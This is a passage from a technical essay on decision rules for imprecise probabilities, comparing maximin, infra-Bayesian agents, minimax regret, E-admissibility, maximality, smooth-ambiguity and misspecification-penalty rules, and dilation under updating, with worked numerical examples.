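In the second row, she would be wrong half the time and lose $1, and the rest of the time she would hear the other question and get nothing. Every plan that includes a bet has a negative lower expectation, so she refuses both bets and gets $0.

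Gelb concludes that betting always has a negative expected payoff for Ingrid. This is true of the nine plans but not of every way she could play. Suppose she tosses a fair coin and answers yes if it lands heads and no if it lands tails, whatever the question. If Omega can't foresee how the coin will land, she is right with probability 1/2 whichever question it picks and whatever the correct answers are. Her expected payoff is then $0.05 under every distribution in the set, provided she sticks to the plan after the coin has landed. Under the maximin rule, she should then bet.

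Saying yes to both questions and saying no to both each have a lower expectation of −$0.475, but they fail in different cases. If both answers are yes, for instance, the first plan always wins and the second always loses. Tossing a coin to choose between the plans hedges in the same way as tossing one to choose between the two colours of urn B.

If Omega can foresee the coin, it knows which of the two plans Ingrid will follow and can pick the question accordingly. The lower expectation is again −$0.475, so she should refuse. If she knows only that Omega foresees the coin with probability at most q, betting is worthwhile when q is below 2/21. The calculation is the same as for Bob's bet with a weight of ε on the worst case.

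### The minimax theorem

Ingrid cannot guarantee an expected payoff above $0.05, even with a coin. Her set includes a distribution under which Omega picks the question at random, without regard to the answers, so every bet has an expected payoff of $0.05. This is a *least favourable distribution* because an agent that knew it could expect at most $0.05, and no other distribution in the set would lower that maximum.

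So the most Ingrid can guarantee equals the most an informed agent could expect under the least favourable distribution. John von Neumann proved the original version of this *minimax theorem* for games in 1928. For a credal set K and a finite number of policies, it states that if the agent can randomize independently of everything that K leaves open, then

max over randomized policies of (min over p in K of expected utility) = min over p in K of (max over policies of expected utility).

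The left side can't be larger, because a policy that guarantees some amount gets at least that amount under the least favourable distribution. For the other direction, suppose there are two policies, and let each p in K correspond to the point whose coordinates are their expected utilities under p. These points form a convex region because K is convex. Let v be the right side of the equation. Under every p, at least one policy gets v or more, so no point of the region lies in the quadrant where both coordinates are below v. A straight line can therefore separate the region from that quadrant, and its slope determines two weights, adding up to one, for which the weighted average of the coordinates is at least v everywhere in the region. An agent that randomizes between the policies with those weights gets an expected utility of at least v under every p in K.

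Without randomization, the two sides can differ. If Ingrid has only her nine plans, the left side is $0, while the right side is still $0.05.

A maximin agent with a trustworthy coin therefore always behaves like some Bayesian, because its policy is also one of the best against the least favourable distribution. Credal sets are still useful because other policies can do equally well against that distribution but lack the maximin policy's guarantee. Bob's symmetric weights were a least favourable distribution, and every way of betting had the same value under them, so he had no reason to toss a coin instead of always betting yes. The maximin rule selects the coin toss because only the coin protects him from Omega.

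The matching distribution also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent may have one of two tickets:

| Tickets on offer | Least favourable probability of heads | Maximin choice | Guaranteed expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 on heads, or 1 on tails | 0.5 | each with probability 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 on heads, or 1 on tails | 0.25 | heads ticket with probability 1/4 | 0.75 |

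A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.5 in both cases takes the heads ticket in the second, which has a lower expectation of 0.6. One who gives heads a probability of 0.25 takes the tails ticket in the first, which has a lower expectation of 0.2. Neither belief produces the maximin agent's choices in both cases. To describe that agent as a Bayesian, we would have to say that its opinion of the coin changes whenever the prizes do.

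### Why infra-Bayesians avoid random policies

Kosoy and Appel nevertheless restrict their agents to deterministic policies. A random policy requires a source of random bits that nothing else in the world can read or influence. An agent that is part of the world may not have one, because it may be too small to contain a good random number generator, or its generator may be insecure or biased. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat the generator as part of the environment. The agent deterministically decides to consult it and acts on the result, and each hypothesis specifies how far the agent can rely on it.

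This covers both versions of Ingrid's problem. If she trusts the coin, it is fair and independent of Omega's choice under every distribution in her set. Looking at the coin and answering accordingly is then a deterministic policy whose worst expected value is $0.05. If she doesn't trust the coin, the set also includes distributions in which Omega's choice depends on it, so she refuses.

Deterministic policies also allow what Kosoy and Appel call the *Nirvana trick*, for environments that depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $100 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1. A hypothesis can contain two environments, one for each prediction. Without the trick, the maximin agent takes both boxes, because that guarantees $1, while taking the closed box alone could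 leave it with nothing. The trick is to assign infinite utility to any case where the agent's action contradicts the prediction, so that such a case is never the worst one. The worst case is then $100 for taking the closed box alone and $1 for taking both, so the agent takes the closed box alone. The trick fails with random policies, because any policy with some chance of contradicting each prediction would have infinite expected utility. It can also fail if the prediction concerns a situation that never arises, because the agent then never acts in a way that contradicts a false prediction. Assigning infinite utility to something impossible looks like a hack, but one can equally say that no future is possible after a false prediction. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the hypotheses contain *semi-environments*, in which the probabilities of the next observation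 may add up to less than one.

### The Game of Drawers

In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares argues that the maximin rule does not provide the caution it seems to promise. His example has two boxes with two drawers each. The agent faces one of the boxes, doesn't know which, has no probabilities for it, and must choose a drawer:

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (expectation $3) | gain $2 |
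| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (expectation $5) | gain $10 |
| Lower expectation | $3 | $2 |

The rule picks drawer A, which has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 whichever box it is, over drawer B, which guarantees a gain. Soares expects most people to choose drawer B.

The example shows that the maximin rule is cautious only about unknown probabilities. The rule takes the minimum over the distributions in the set, but under each distribution it uses the ordinary expected value, however widely the payoffs vary. It isn't cautious about the size of a bet either. The lower expectation L satisfies L(cf) = c·L(f) for c ≥ 0, so an agent that can choose its stake at fixed odds, and whose utility is proportional to money, should bet as much as it can if L(f) is positive and nothing if L(f) is negative.

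But a Bayesian who values money in proportion to its amount is just as reckless. If she knows that she faces box 1, she also takes drawer A, because $3 is more than $2. The choice looks absurd because of the $1,000 loss, which both rules take into account through the utility function. If each dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained, drawer A has an expected utility of −987 in box 1 and −985 in box 2, and both rules select drawer B. Soares himself says that caution belongs in the conversion of money into utility. The gamble's apparent absurdity is therefore not evidence against maximin in particular.

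Part of the objection remains even if the numbers are utilities and there are no gambles inside the drawers. Suppose drawer A gives 3 in box 1 and 5 in box 2, and drawer B gives 2 and 10. The maximin agent still chooses A, which gains it 1 unit if it faces box 1 and loses it 5 if it faces box 2. A Bayesian chooses A only if her probability for box 1 is above 5/6, but the maximin agent does so whenever its set includes any probability above 5/6, whatever else the set includes. This is a real drawback, and it comes from ignoring how much a policy gives up where the worst case doesn't hold. It matters less if the agent has evidence about the box, because an agent that can rule out probabilities above 5/6 for box 1 chooses drawer B under the maximin rule too.

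Another of Soares's examples is a tennis match that has already taken place. The agent is certain that one player was much better than the other but doesn't know which, so it uses the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the probability that Anabel won. A bookmaker offers odds of a billion to one on the player of the agent's choice. The lower expectation of a bet on either player is the loss of the whole stake, so the agent refuses, which is plainly foolish. The situation is the same as with Ingrid's coin. If the agent tosses a coin to pick the player, it wins with probability 1/2 whoever won the match, and its expected gain is about half a billion times the stake. The toss helps even if the bookmaker knows the result, as long as the bookmaker can't control the coin. The fact that the match is over also doesn't by itself justify using the whole interval. If the agent can say only that each player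 had at least a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the lower expectation of a bet on either is about 1,000 times the stake.

### Does the worst case swamp everything else?

Soares's other complaint is that a maximin agent has to play defensively forever, even when nature is doing it favours. A commenter on Kosoy and Appel's introduction raises a similar worry. In the worst case one has a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody chooses policies by how well they do in that case. Another commenter imagines an agent at a row of slot machines that can't exclude a meteor strike. Let a utility of 1 be the best possible outcome, and suppose the agent can either play the better machine or use its time to say goodbye to its friends:

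| | No meteor | Meteor | Lower expectation, one set containing both cases | With weights of 95% and 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Say goodbye | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.048 |

The commenter is right that if the agent has no probabilities at all for the meteor, both cases belong to a single set, and the agent should say goodbye under the maximin rule.

Kosoy replies that infra-Bayesianism "assumes the worst only of that which is not only unknown but ...". An infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses, each of them a set, and assumes the worst only within each set. If one of these hypotheses puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, the agent can learn that this hypothesis is correct and plan accordingly.

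In the last column of the table, for example, the agent gives a weight of 95% to the hypothesis that the machines work as usual and 5% to the hypothesis that the meteor comes, and averages the two lower expectations. Playing is far better, because the choice makes little difference if the meteor comes. A hypothesis under which every policy has the *same* lower expectation doesn't affect the comparison, however terrible it is. The objection therefore fails for disasters that the agent can't do anything about.

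Some bad hypotheses still affect the agent's choice. Suppose that under one hypothesis the harm the agent can suffer grows with the amount of energy available, so that burning fuel for no other purpose makes it safer. Let w be the weight on an ordinary world, in which the agent loses a by burning the fuel, and let b be what it gains by burning the fuel under the hostile hypothesis. It leaves the fuel unburned if w·a is greater than (1 − w)·b. With w = 0.95 and a = 0.5, no b between 0 and 1 is large enough to make it burn the fuel, but with w = 0.6 and the same a, any b above 0.75 is. Kosoy's reply therefore works only if the agent gives such hostile hypotheses little weight, and those weights are probabilities, for which the agent needs a source.

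Whether a maximin agent must stay defensive also depends on what its set allows to vary. Kosoy and Appel call the force that picks the worst case "Murphy", but this is only a name for the minimum over the set, so Murphy can pick only what the set allows. Suppose the agent can bet one unit at even odds on each toss of a coin or stay out. In one hypothesis, the coin has the same bias on every toss, and its probability of heads is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. An agent that bets on whichever side has come up more often will eventually win at least 60% of its bets, so over a long series it can guarantee an average of nearly 0.2 units per toss. Under this hypothesis, the maximin rule favours learning from experience. In another hypothesis, the bias may change arbitrarily from toss to toss. Past tosses are then no guide to later ones, and no policy guarantees more than the 0 units the agent gets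 by staying out. If this is the agent's only hypothesis, Soares is right, and the agent will keep refusing to bet even if the coin lands heads a thousand times in a row.

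## Other rules for choosing with a set of distributions

The maximin rule is only one way to choose with a credal set, and other rules disagree with it even in very simple problems. Suppose an event A has a probability p between 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent must take one of three acts, with payoffs in units of utility:

| Act | If A happens | If A doesn't happen | Expected utility at p = 0.3 | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.7 |
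| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| g | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| h | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Schervish and colleagues use three acts of this kind to compare decision rules. The maximin rule picks h because its lower expectation is 4, while f and g each have a lower expectation of 3.

### Rules that need only the set

The *maximax rule* picks the act with the highest upper expectation, so the agent takes f or g, which both have an upper expectation of 7. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives the lower expectation a weight of α and the upper expectation a weight of 1 − α. Both f and g are then worth 3α + 7(1 − α) = 7 − 4α, so the *Hurwicz rule* picks h when α exceeds 3/4. With only two outcomes, the rule of Gajdos and colleagues, which shrinks the set towards its centre, is a Hurwicz rule with α = (1 + ε)/2.

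*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. An act's regret under a distribution is how much less it gives than the best available act under that distribution. At p = 0.3, f gives 3 and g gives 7, so the regret of f is 4. The regret of g is also 4 at p = 0.7, but the regret of h is never above 3, so the rule picks h. In Soares's example with two boxes, maximin selects drawer A, but minimax regret selects drawer B, because the regret of B is at most 1 unit and the regret of A can be 5.

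The drawback of minimax regret is that the choice between two acts can depend on a third act that the agent doesn't take. If only f and h are on offer, f's largest regret is 1 (at p = 0.3) and h's is 3 (at p = 0.7), so the agent takes f. If g is also on offer, the agent takes h instead.

E-admissibility, which requires an act to be best under at least one distribution in the set, permits f and g but not h. Act f is best when p is at least 0.5, and g is best when p is at most 0.5. Act h is never best, because the better of f and g always has an expected utility of at least 5. Levi formulated this rule, and it fits his view of a credal set as a collection of permissible opinions. If the members of a committee had probabilities for A ranging from 0.3 to 0.7, each would vote for f or g. E-admissibility also depends on which acts are available, since h is permissible when f is the only alternative.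 But unlike under minimax regret, adding an act can never make a forbidden act permissible.

*Maximality*, which Walley appears to endorse, forbids an act only if some other act has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, explains that the agent rejects an act if it would pay to exchange that act for another. The agent wouldn't pay to exchange h for f, which is worse than h when p is below 0.4, or for g, which is worse than h when p is above 0.6. So the rule permits all three acts, even though at every p at least one of f and g is better than h.

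*Interval dominance* is more permissive still. It forbids an act only if its upper expectation is below another act's lower expectation. Suppose a fourth act pays 10.5 if A happens and loses 1.5 otherwise. Its expected utility is 12p − 1.5, which is below f's 10p for every p up to 0.7, so maximality forbids it. But its upper expectation is 6.9, above the 4 that h guarantees, so interval dominance permits it. Troffaes points out that interval dominance is faster to compute. With n acts, it requires 2n expectations, one lower and one upper for each act, while maximality requires n² − n lower expectations, one for each ordered pair. An agent can therefore use interval dominance to discard some acts before applying a stricter rule.

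Troffaes proves that every maximax act is E-admissible, every E-admissible act is maximal, and every maximal act survives interval dominance. A maximax act is E-admissible because it is best under the distribution that gives it the highest expected utility. Troffaes also proves that every maximin act is maximal, since an act that beat it under every distribution would have a higher worst-case expected utility. But a maximin act need not be E-admissible, and h is an example.

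If the agent narrows its set, the three permissive rules can only remove acts from those permitted, whereas maximin can permit acts it had previously excluded. For example, if the agent learns that p is between 0.45 and 0.55, maximin switches from h to f or g, whose lower expectations have risen to 4.5.

### What happens when the agent can mix acts

An agent that can take half of f and half of g gets 5 whether A happens or not. A fair coin does the same in expectation, provided that the coin is independent of A. Adding this mixture changes most of the verdicts:

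| Rule | Choice from f, g and h | Choice when the even mixture is also available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | h | mixture |
| Maximax | f or g | f or g |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | f or g | mixture |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.8 | h | mixture |
| Minimax regret | h | mixture |
| E-admissibility | f or g | f, g or mixture |
| Maximality | f, g or h | f, g or mixture |

No rule in the table now permits h. Troffaes uses a similar example against maximality, in which a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7. Maximality permits an act that pays 2.35 for sure, but a lottery between two of the other acts has an expected payoff of 2.4 whatever the probability of heads. He concludes that perhaps we should not count the sure 2.35 as optimal.

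E-admissibility avoids this problem. If an act is at least as good as every alternative under some p in the set, it is also at least as good as any mixture of them under p. Schervish and colleagues cite a theorem of Walley's that maximality and E-admissibility agree whenever the agent can mix its options freely and the set of distributions is closed. The two rules therefore disagree over h only when the agent must choose a single act and has no coin it trusts to randomize with. Kosoy and Appel expect an agent that is part of its environment to be in this situation.

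Schervish and colleagues also mention the principle that a rule that forbids two acts should forbid any mixture of them. E-admissibility satisfies this principle, but maximin violates it, because it forbids f and g when h is available but selects their mixture over h. Whether this is a fault depends on whether one values hedging.

None of the three rules exposes the agent to a sure loss by the standard that Schervish and colleagues use. A bet is favourable if the rule selects only that bet when the alternative is not betting. If several favourable bets together lost money in every state, their total expected payoff would be negative under every p in the set, so for each p at least one of them would have a negative expected payoff. But under each of the three rules, a bet with a negative expected payoff under some p in the set is not favourable.

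### Choosing among the acts that a rule permits

An agent that follows E-admissibility still has to choose between f and g, and in Levi's theory it does so with a second test, such as how secure each option is. If security means the lower expectation, f and g tie at 3 and the agent may take either. If f paid 1 instead of 0 when A doesn't happen, its lower expectation would be 3.7 and the agent would take f. It would not take h, even though h guarantees 4, because h fails the first test. With the original payoffs, if the even mixture of f and g is available, it passes the first test because it is among the best options at p = 0.5, and it wins the second with a lower expectation of 5.

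*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) pairs a permissive rule with a decisive one. It considers a policymaker still working out her preferences, for example on environmental policy. A preference is *objectively rational* if she can convince others that she is right, and *subjectively rational* if nobody can convince her that she is wrong. She objectively prefers one act to another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in her set. Her subjective preferences follow the maximin rule with the same set.

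The objective relation often doesn't determine a choice, because evidence rarely compels everyone to agree. Gilboa and colleagues do not regard this incompleteness as irrational, but eventually the policymaker has to decide. If a theory doesn't describe how she does so, her well-argued objective preferences may have little to do with what she does. Gilboa and colleagues compare this to the law, where a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and the default is acquittal, but a civil court has to decide between two parties with no obvious default.

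Two conditions connect the relations. *Consistency* means that her choices respect every objective preference. *Caution* means that she regards a sure payoff as at least as good as an uncertain act unless the act is objectively at least as good as the payoff. Together these conditions lead to the maximin rule, as a comparison of f with a sure payoff x shows. If x is at most 3, f is at least as good as x under every distribution, so by consistency she regards f as at least as good. If x is above 3, f is worse than x at p = 0.3, so by caution she regards x as at least as good. So f is worth exactly 3 to her, which is its lower expectation.

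The argument for maximin depends almost entirely on caution. The Hurwicz rule satisfies consistency whatever its α, as does any average over the set, but with α = 0.5 an agent values f at 5 and prefers it to a sure 4. The argument therefore supports maximin for someone who already thinks that sure things should win by default, but it does not show why they should. Gilboa and colleagues' pairing also relies on unanimous comparisons between acts, as maximality does. An agent that first applied E-admissibility could not then apply an unrestricted maximin rule, because maximin picks h.

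### Averaging after a curve

Averaging the expected payoffs of an act reduces the set to its mean. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji avoid this in their *smooth model* (2005) by applying an increasing concave function φ to each expected utility before taking the average. If the second-order weights are w₁, …, wₘ, the agent ranks an act by

Σᵢ wᵢ·φ(expected utility under pᵢ).

Applying the inverse of φ to this average converts it back into units of utility. Suppose the agent puts half its weight on p = 0.3 and half on p = 0.7, so that f has an expected utility of 3 or 7:

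| φ(x) | Value of f, and of g | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 5 | f or g |
| ln x | √21 ≈ 4.58 | f or g |
| −1/x | 4.20 | f or g |
| −1/x² | 3.90 | h |

For the last row, the average of 1/9 and 1/49 is about 0.0658, and 1/√0.0658 ≈ 3.90. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary averaging. The more sharply φ curves, the more a low expected utility counts against an act, and in the limit f is worth 3, as under maximin. This rule separates what the agent believes about the possible distributions from how much it dislikes not knowing which is right. It can also justify choosing h, which ordinary averaging cannot do with any weights.

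But the agent needs weights again, and they can change the choice. Suppose it spreads them evenly over the range from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of putting half on each end. The average of 1/x² for x between 3 and 7 is 1/21. With φ(x) = −1/x², f is then worth √21 ≈ 4.58, and the agent switches back from h to f or g. So under the smooth model, the agent still faces the difficulty of choosing second-order weights and also has to choose a curve.

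### A penalty for departing from a reference distribution

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a different rule from control theory. The agent has one reference distribution q but suspects that it is wrong. It evaluates an act by its expected utility under the worst distribution p, but adds a penalty for p's KL divergence from q:

V(f) = min over all p of [expected utility of f under p + θ·D(p‖q)].

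One can picture an opponent who may alter the probabilities but must give the agent θ units of utility for each nat of divergence from q. A small θ does little to deter alterations, so it represents a strong fear that q is wrong. As θ grows, the rule approaches ordinary expected utility under q.

Suppose q gives A a probability of 0.5, so that f has an expected utility of 5 under q. With θ = 10, the worst distribution gives A a probability of about 0.27. This reduces the expected utility of f to 2.69 but adds a penalty of 1.11, so f is worth 3.80 and the agent takes h. With θ = 20, f is worth 4.38 and the agent takes f or g. The agent switches at a θ of about 12. This *multiplier rule* has no fixed boundary between the distributions that count and those that don't, so the worst distribution can give A a probability of 0.27 even though that lies outside the interval from 0.3 to 0.7.

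The agent doesn't have to search through all distributions, because the minimum has an explicit formula:

V(f) = −θ·ln(average of e^(−f/θ) under q).

For f and θ = 10, the average is (e⁻¹ + 1)/2 ≈ 0.684, and −10·ln 0.684 ≈ 3.80. The formula also implies that the agent chooses among f, g and h exactly like a Bayesian who fully trusts q but has the more sharply curved utility function −e^(−x/θ). So we can't tell from these choices whether the agent doubts its probabilities or just dislikes risk. The distinction matters if some chances are known, because in Hansen and Sargent's theory the agent can value a fair lottery at its expected utility while still doubting its own probability for A.

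Under the multiplier rule, an agent becomes more cautious as the stakes grow. With θ = 20, the agent values f at 4.38 and prefers it to a sure 4. If we double every payoff, it values f at only 7.60 and prefers the sure 8. A maximin agent ranks the two acts the same way at any scale.

### Doubting every distribution in the set

Hansen and Sargent later extended the penalty from a single reference distribution to a set. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, work out which preferences lead to this kind of rule. A policymaker might have several climate models, for instance, and expect all of them to be simplifications. These are her *structured* models, which have some scientific or economic motivation. Every other distribution is *unstructured*, and she considers it only to find out what could go wrong if the structured models are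 mistaken. For a set Q of structured models, the KL version of the rule is

V(f) = min over all p of [expected utility of f under p + θ·D(p, Q)],

where D(p, Q) is the smallest KL divergence of p from any member of Q. Distributions in Q carry no penalty, and the others carry a larger penalty the further they are from Q.

One can calculate this by finding the multiplier value for each member of Q and taking the smallest. If Q contains every p from 0.3 to 0.7, the smallest value of f comes from p = 0.3. It is 2.51 with θ = 20 and 2.10 with θ = 10, while maximin gives 3. All of these are below 4, so the agent takes h. If h gave 2.8 instead of 4, an agent using maximin would pick f or g, while the agent with θ = 20 would still pick h. If p is really 0.25, which is outside Q, h is better than f, because f then has an expected utility of only 2.5.

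Other measures of distance can replace the KL divergence, such as one that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the Gini index. An act's value is then its mean minus its variance divided by 2θ, as long as improving the act's payoffs never lowers this value. The agent again takes the smallest value over Q. For f and θ = 20, this is 3 − 21/40 = 2.475, close to the 2.51 under the KL penalty.

Maximin corresponds to an infinite penalty on every distribution outside Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe a maximin agent as *misspecification neutral*, meaning that it is averse to not knowing which model is right but is not concerned that all of them may be wrong. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* draws the same distinction.

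The axioms for this rule are close to those behind Gilboa and colleagues' pairing. The policymaker has two preference relations, an incomplete one for which acts she finds at least as good on reflection and a complete one for what she chooses. Together they satisfy consistency and caution. One act is at least as good as another on reflection if its multiplier value is at least as high for every structured model. With a single model, this relation is complete, so she can compare any two acts even though she doubts the model.

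Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that this agent can't satisfy certainty-independence, one of the conditions from which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maximin. When Q is convex, any agent in the Cerreia-Vioglio framework that satisfies it is misspecification neutral. In the doubled bet, mixing the doubled f half and half with a sure payoff of zero gives f, and mixing a sure 8 with zero in the same way gives 4. Under certainty-independence, an agent that prefers f to 4 must therefore also prefer the doubled f to 8, and the multiplier agent doesn't. The weaker axiom requires only that the agent's preference between two mixtures stay the same when one sure payoff replaces another in both and the proportions don't change.

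### A concern that depends on past errors

These axioms don't determine how large θ should be. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, has the agent set it according to how well its models have predicted. The agent updates its weights on the models by Bayes' rule and ranks each action by the weighted average of its multiplier values, one for each model. Meanwhile, it adjusts its concern, which is 1/θ. After t observations,

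1/θ = (log-likelihood ratio)/(c·t),

where c is a positive constant. The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting distribution from a much larger class gives the data, minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent's best-fitting model gives them. If one of the models is true, this ratio divided by t goes to zero, and so does the concern. If none is true, it settles at the KL divergence of the nearest model from the truth, assuming the agent's behaviour settles too.

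Lanzani gives an example in which ordinary Bayesian averaging does worse than a safe option. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent's two models give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, with equal prior weights. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong bet loses 1, and not betting earns 0. The 0.4 model is closer to the truth in KL divergence, so a Bayesian comes to trust it, bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss.

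Under Lanzani's rule, the log-likelihood ratio per toss settles at 0.6·ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.2·ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081. Given the model with 0.4, the multiplier value of betting on tails is positive only if the agent's concern, 1/θ, is below ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. If c is below 0.2, the concern ends up above that threshold and the agent stays out of the bet. With a larger c, the agent keeps betting and losing.

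Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the probability that one of the models assigns. The agent's concern fades, and it eventually bets on heads and earns an average of 0.8 per toss. A maximin agent that kept both models in its set and could choose only among the three actions would stay out forever, because the lowest expected payoff under the two models is −0.2 for heads and −0.8 for tails.

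Lanzani asks for two properties that these examples illustrate. *Safety* means that the agent's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below what it could guarantee against every possible outcome, which here is the 0 from staying out. *Consistency* means that the average is nearly the best possible when some model is true or nearly true. For each margin of error and each decision problem that meets certain conditions, some c gives the agent both properties. A rule fails one of them in some problems if concern always grows or always shrinks relative to the average log-likelihood ratio. With the square root of t in place of t, for example, even a tiny error in the best model eventually makes the agent extremely cautious. If concern shrinks too fast, the agent ends up behaving like an ordinary Bayesian, however badly its models fit.

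One condition is that the same model must fit best whatever the agent does. This rules out problems where the agent learns about an action only by trying it, such as choosing among slot machines. The value of c also depends on the decision problem, and Lanzani does not claim that one value works for all. An agent whose log-likelihood ratio settles at 0.081 can't tell from that number alone whether its models are wrong in a way that matters for its bets.

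Its behaviour may also never settle down. In Lanzani's application to central banks, a bank that follows a conservative policy gets results that one of its models explains well, so its concern falls and it tries a more aggressive policy. Its models explain the new results badly, so its concern rises and it returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani relates this to the cycles that Sargent documented in monetary policy.

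A similar mechanism can reduce a common mistake about taxes. Suppose a person can earn 1 unit at no effort cost, taxed at 25%, or 2 units at an effort cost of 0.4, taxed at 50% of the total. Earning 1 is better, with a payoff of 0.75 against 0.6. But someone who earns 2 and assumes that the average tax rate is the same at every income expects only 0.5 from earning 1, so they keep earning 2. Their tax bills match the 50% rate they expect, so ordinary learning doesn't correct the error. Lanzani shows that concern about misspecification can lower effort in such problems, because earning more increases the person's exposure to a tax schedule they don't fully understand.

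### Which guarantees survive when the truth is outside the set?

Suppose the agent's set runs from 0.3 to 0.7 but the true probability of A is 0.2. The expected utilities of f, g and h are then 2, 8 and 4. The true distribution is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the nearest member of the set, and the payoffs range over 10 units, so no act's expected utility can be more than 1 unit below its lower expectation. This limit holds for any rule, but the rules differ in the lower expectations of the acts they select. Maximin selects an act with the highest lower expectation, so it keeps a good guaranteed minimum outside the set. Maximax, E-admissibility and maximality all permit f, which has an expected utility of only 2 here. Their guaranteed minimum is lower than maximin's even when the true distribution is inside the set, because f can do worse than h there too.

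Minimax regret limits how far the agent falls short of the best available act, and this limit also weakens gradually outside the set. For h, the shortfall is at most 3 inside the set and is 4 at p = 0.2, which is outside it. The guarantee is useful if the agent cares about missed opportunities, but not if it needs to secure a minimum payoff, because when every act does badly, an act can have small regret and still have a very low payoff.

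The smooth model has no comparable general guarantee, because a distribution with very little weight has very little influence. With φ(x) = −1/x² and positive expected utilities, though, there is a bound like the one for a Bayesian mixture. If the true distribution has weight w and the model values an act at v, the act's true expected utility is at least v·√w. For example, if p = 0.3 is true and has weight 1/2, the bound for f is 3.90 × 0.707 ≈ 2.76, and f's true expected utility is 3. If the true distribution has no weight, the bound gives no information.

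Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' rule provides a floor for every distribution that has a finite penalty. Since V(f) is a minimum over all p, it follows that

expected utility of f under p ≥ V(f) − θ·D(p, Q).

At p = 0.2 the divergence from the nearest member of the set is about 0.026. With θ = 20, f is worth 2.51 and the penalty is 0.51, so the bound is just under 2, and the true expected utility is exactly 2. For a given θ, the rule selects the act with the highest bound. An agent who uses it accepts a weaker guarantee inside the set than maximin provides, in return for a bound that may fall more slowly outside it. This makes sense only if the agent has some idea how far its models are from the truth.

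With a KL penalty, this floor disappears if an event occurs to which every model in the set gives probability zero. Suppose an act pays 5 unless such an event, B, occurs, in which case it loses 1,000. The penalty for any distribution that gives B positive probability is infinite, so the agent values the act at 5 and prefers it to h, however small θ is. If B's true probability is 1%, the act's expected utility is 0.99 × 5 − 10 = −5.05. Maximin has the same flaw. One of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' axioms requires the agent to be indifferent between two acts if their payoffs are the same with probability 1 under every model. Without that axiom, the rule may use a distance such as total variation, which stays finite for distributions that give B positive probability. The agent can then take B into account, provided that B is among the outcomes it has listed as possible.

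Lanzani's safety result also assumes that the models don't exclude anything that can happen. It concerns long-run averages, so it does not protect an agent that faces a decision only once or has to survive its early mistakes. Such an agent can instead enlarge the set until it is confident that the set contains the truth. Widening the interval to [0.2, 0.8] lowers the guaranteed expectation of f from 3 to 2 but leaves that of h at 4, so the agent's best guarantee stays the same here.

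## Updating a set of distributions on evidence

An agent needs a rule for updating its credal set when it makes an observation. The obvious rule is to condition each member separately. If K is the set and e is the observation, the new set contains the conditional distribution p(·|e) for every p in K that gives e a positive probability. The new set is convex, because any mixture of conditioned members can be obtained by conditioning some mixture of the original members. If K has only one member, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With larger sets, the rule can make an agent less certain whatever it observes, prevent it from learning, or lead it to abandon a good plan.

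### News that makes a fair coin uncertain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Roger White. You know nothing about some claim X, but White knows whether it is true. He takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He uses paint to hide which side is heads, then tosses the coin, and you see which claim lands face up.

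Let x be the probability of X. The four cases are:

| | X is true | X is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | "X" shows, probability x/2 | "not X" shows, probability (1 − x)/2 |
| Tails | "not X" shows, probability x/2 | "X" shows, probability (1 − x)/2 |

"X" shows with probability 1/2, whatever x is. The probability of heads is x given that "X" shows, and 1 − x given that "not X" shows. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, seeing either claim spreads the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. This effect is called *dilation*. It doesn't require complete ignorance. If x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of heads spreads to that same interval.

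Suppose a bet wins 1.10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Before seeing the coin, a maximin agent values the bet at 0.05 and accepts. After seeing it, the agent refuses, because the bet's lowest expected value over the set of distributions is now −1 (or −0.16 with the narrower interval). An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.05 *not* to look at the coin. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that free information is worth having before a decision.

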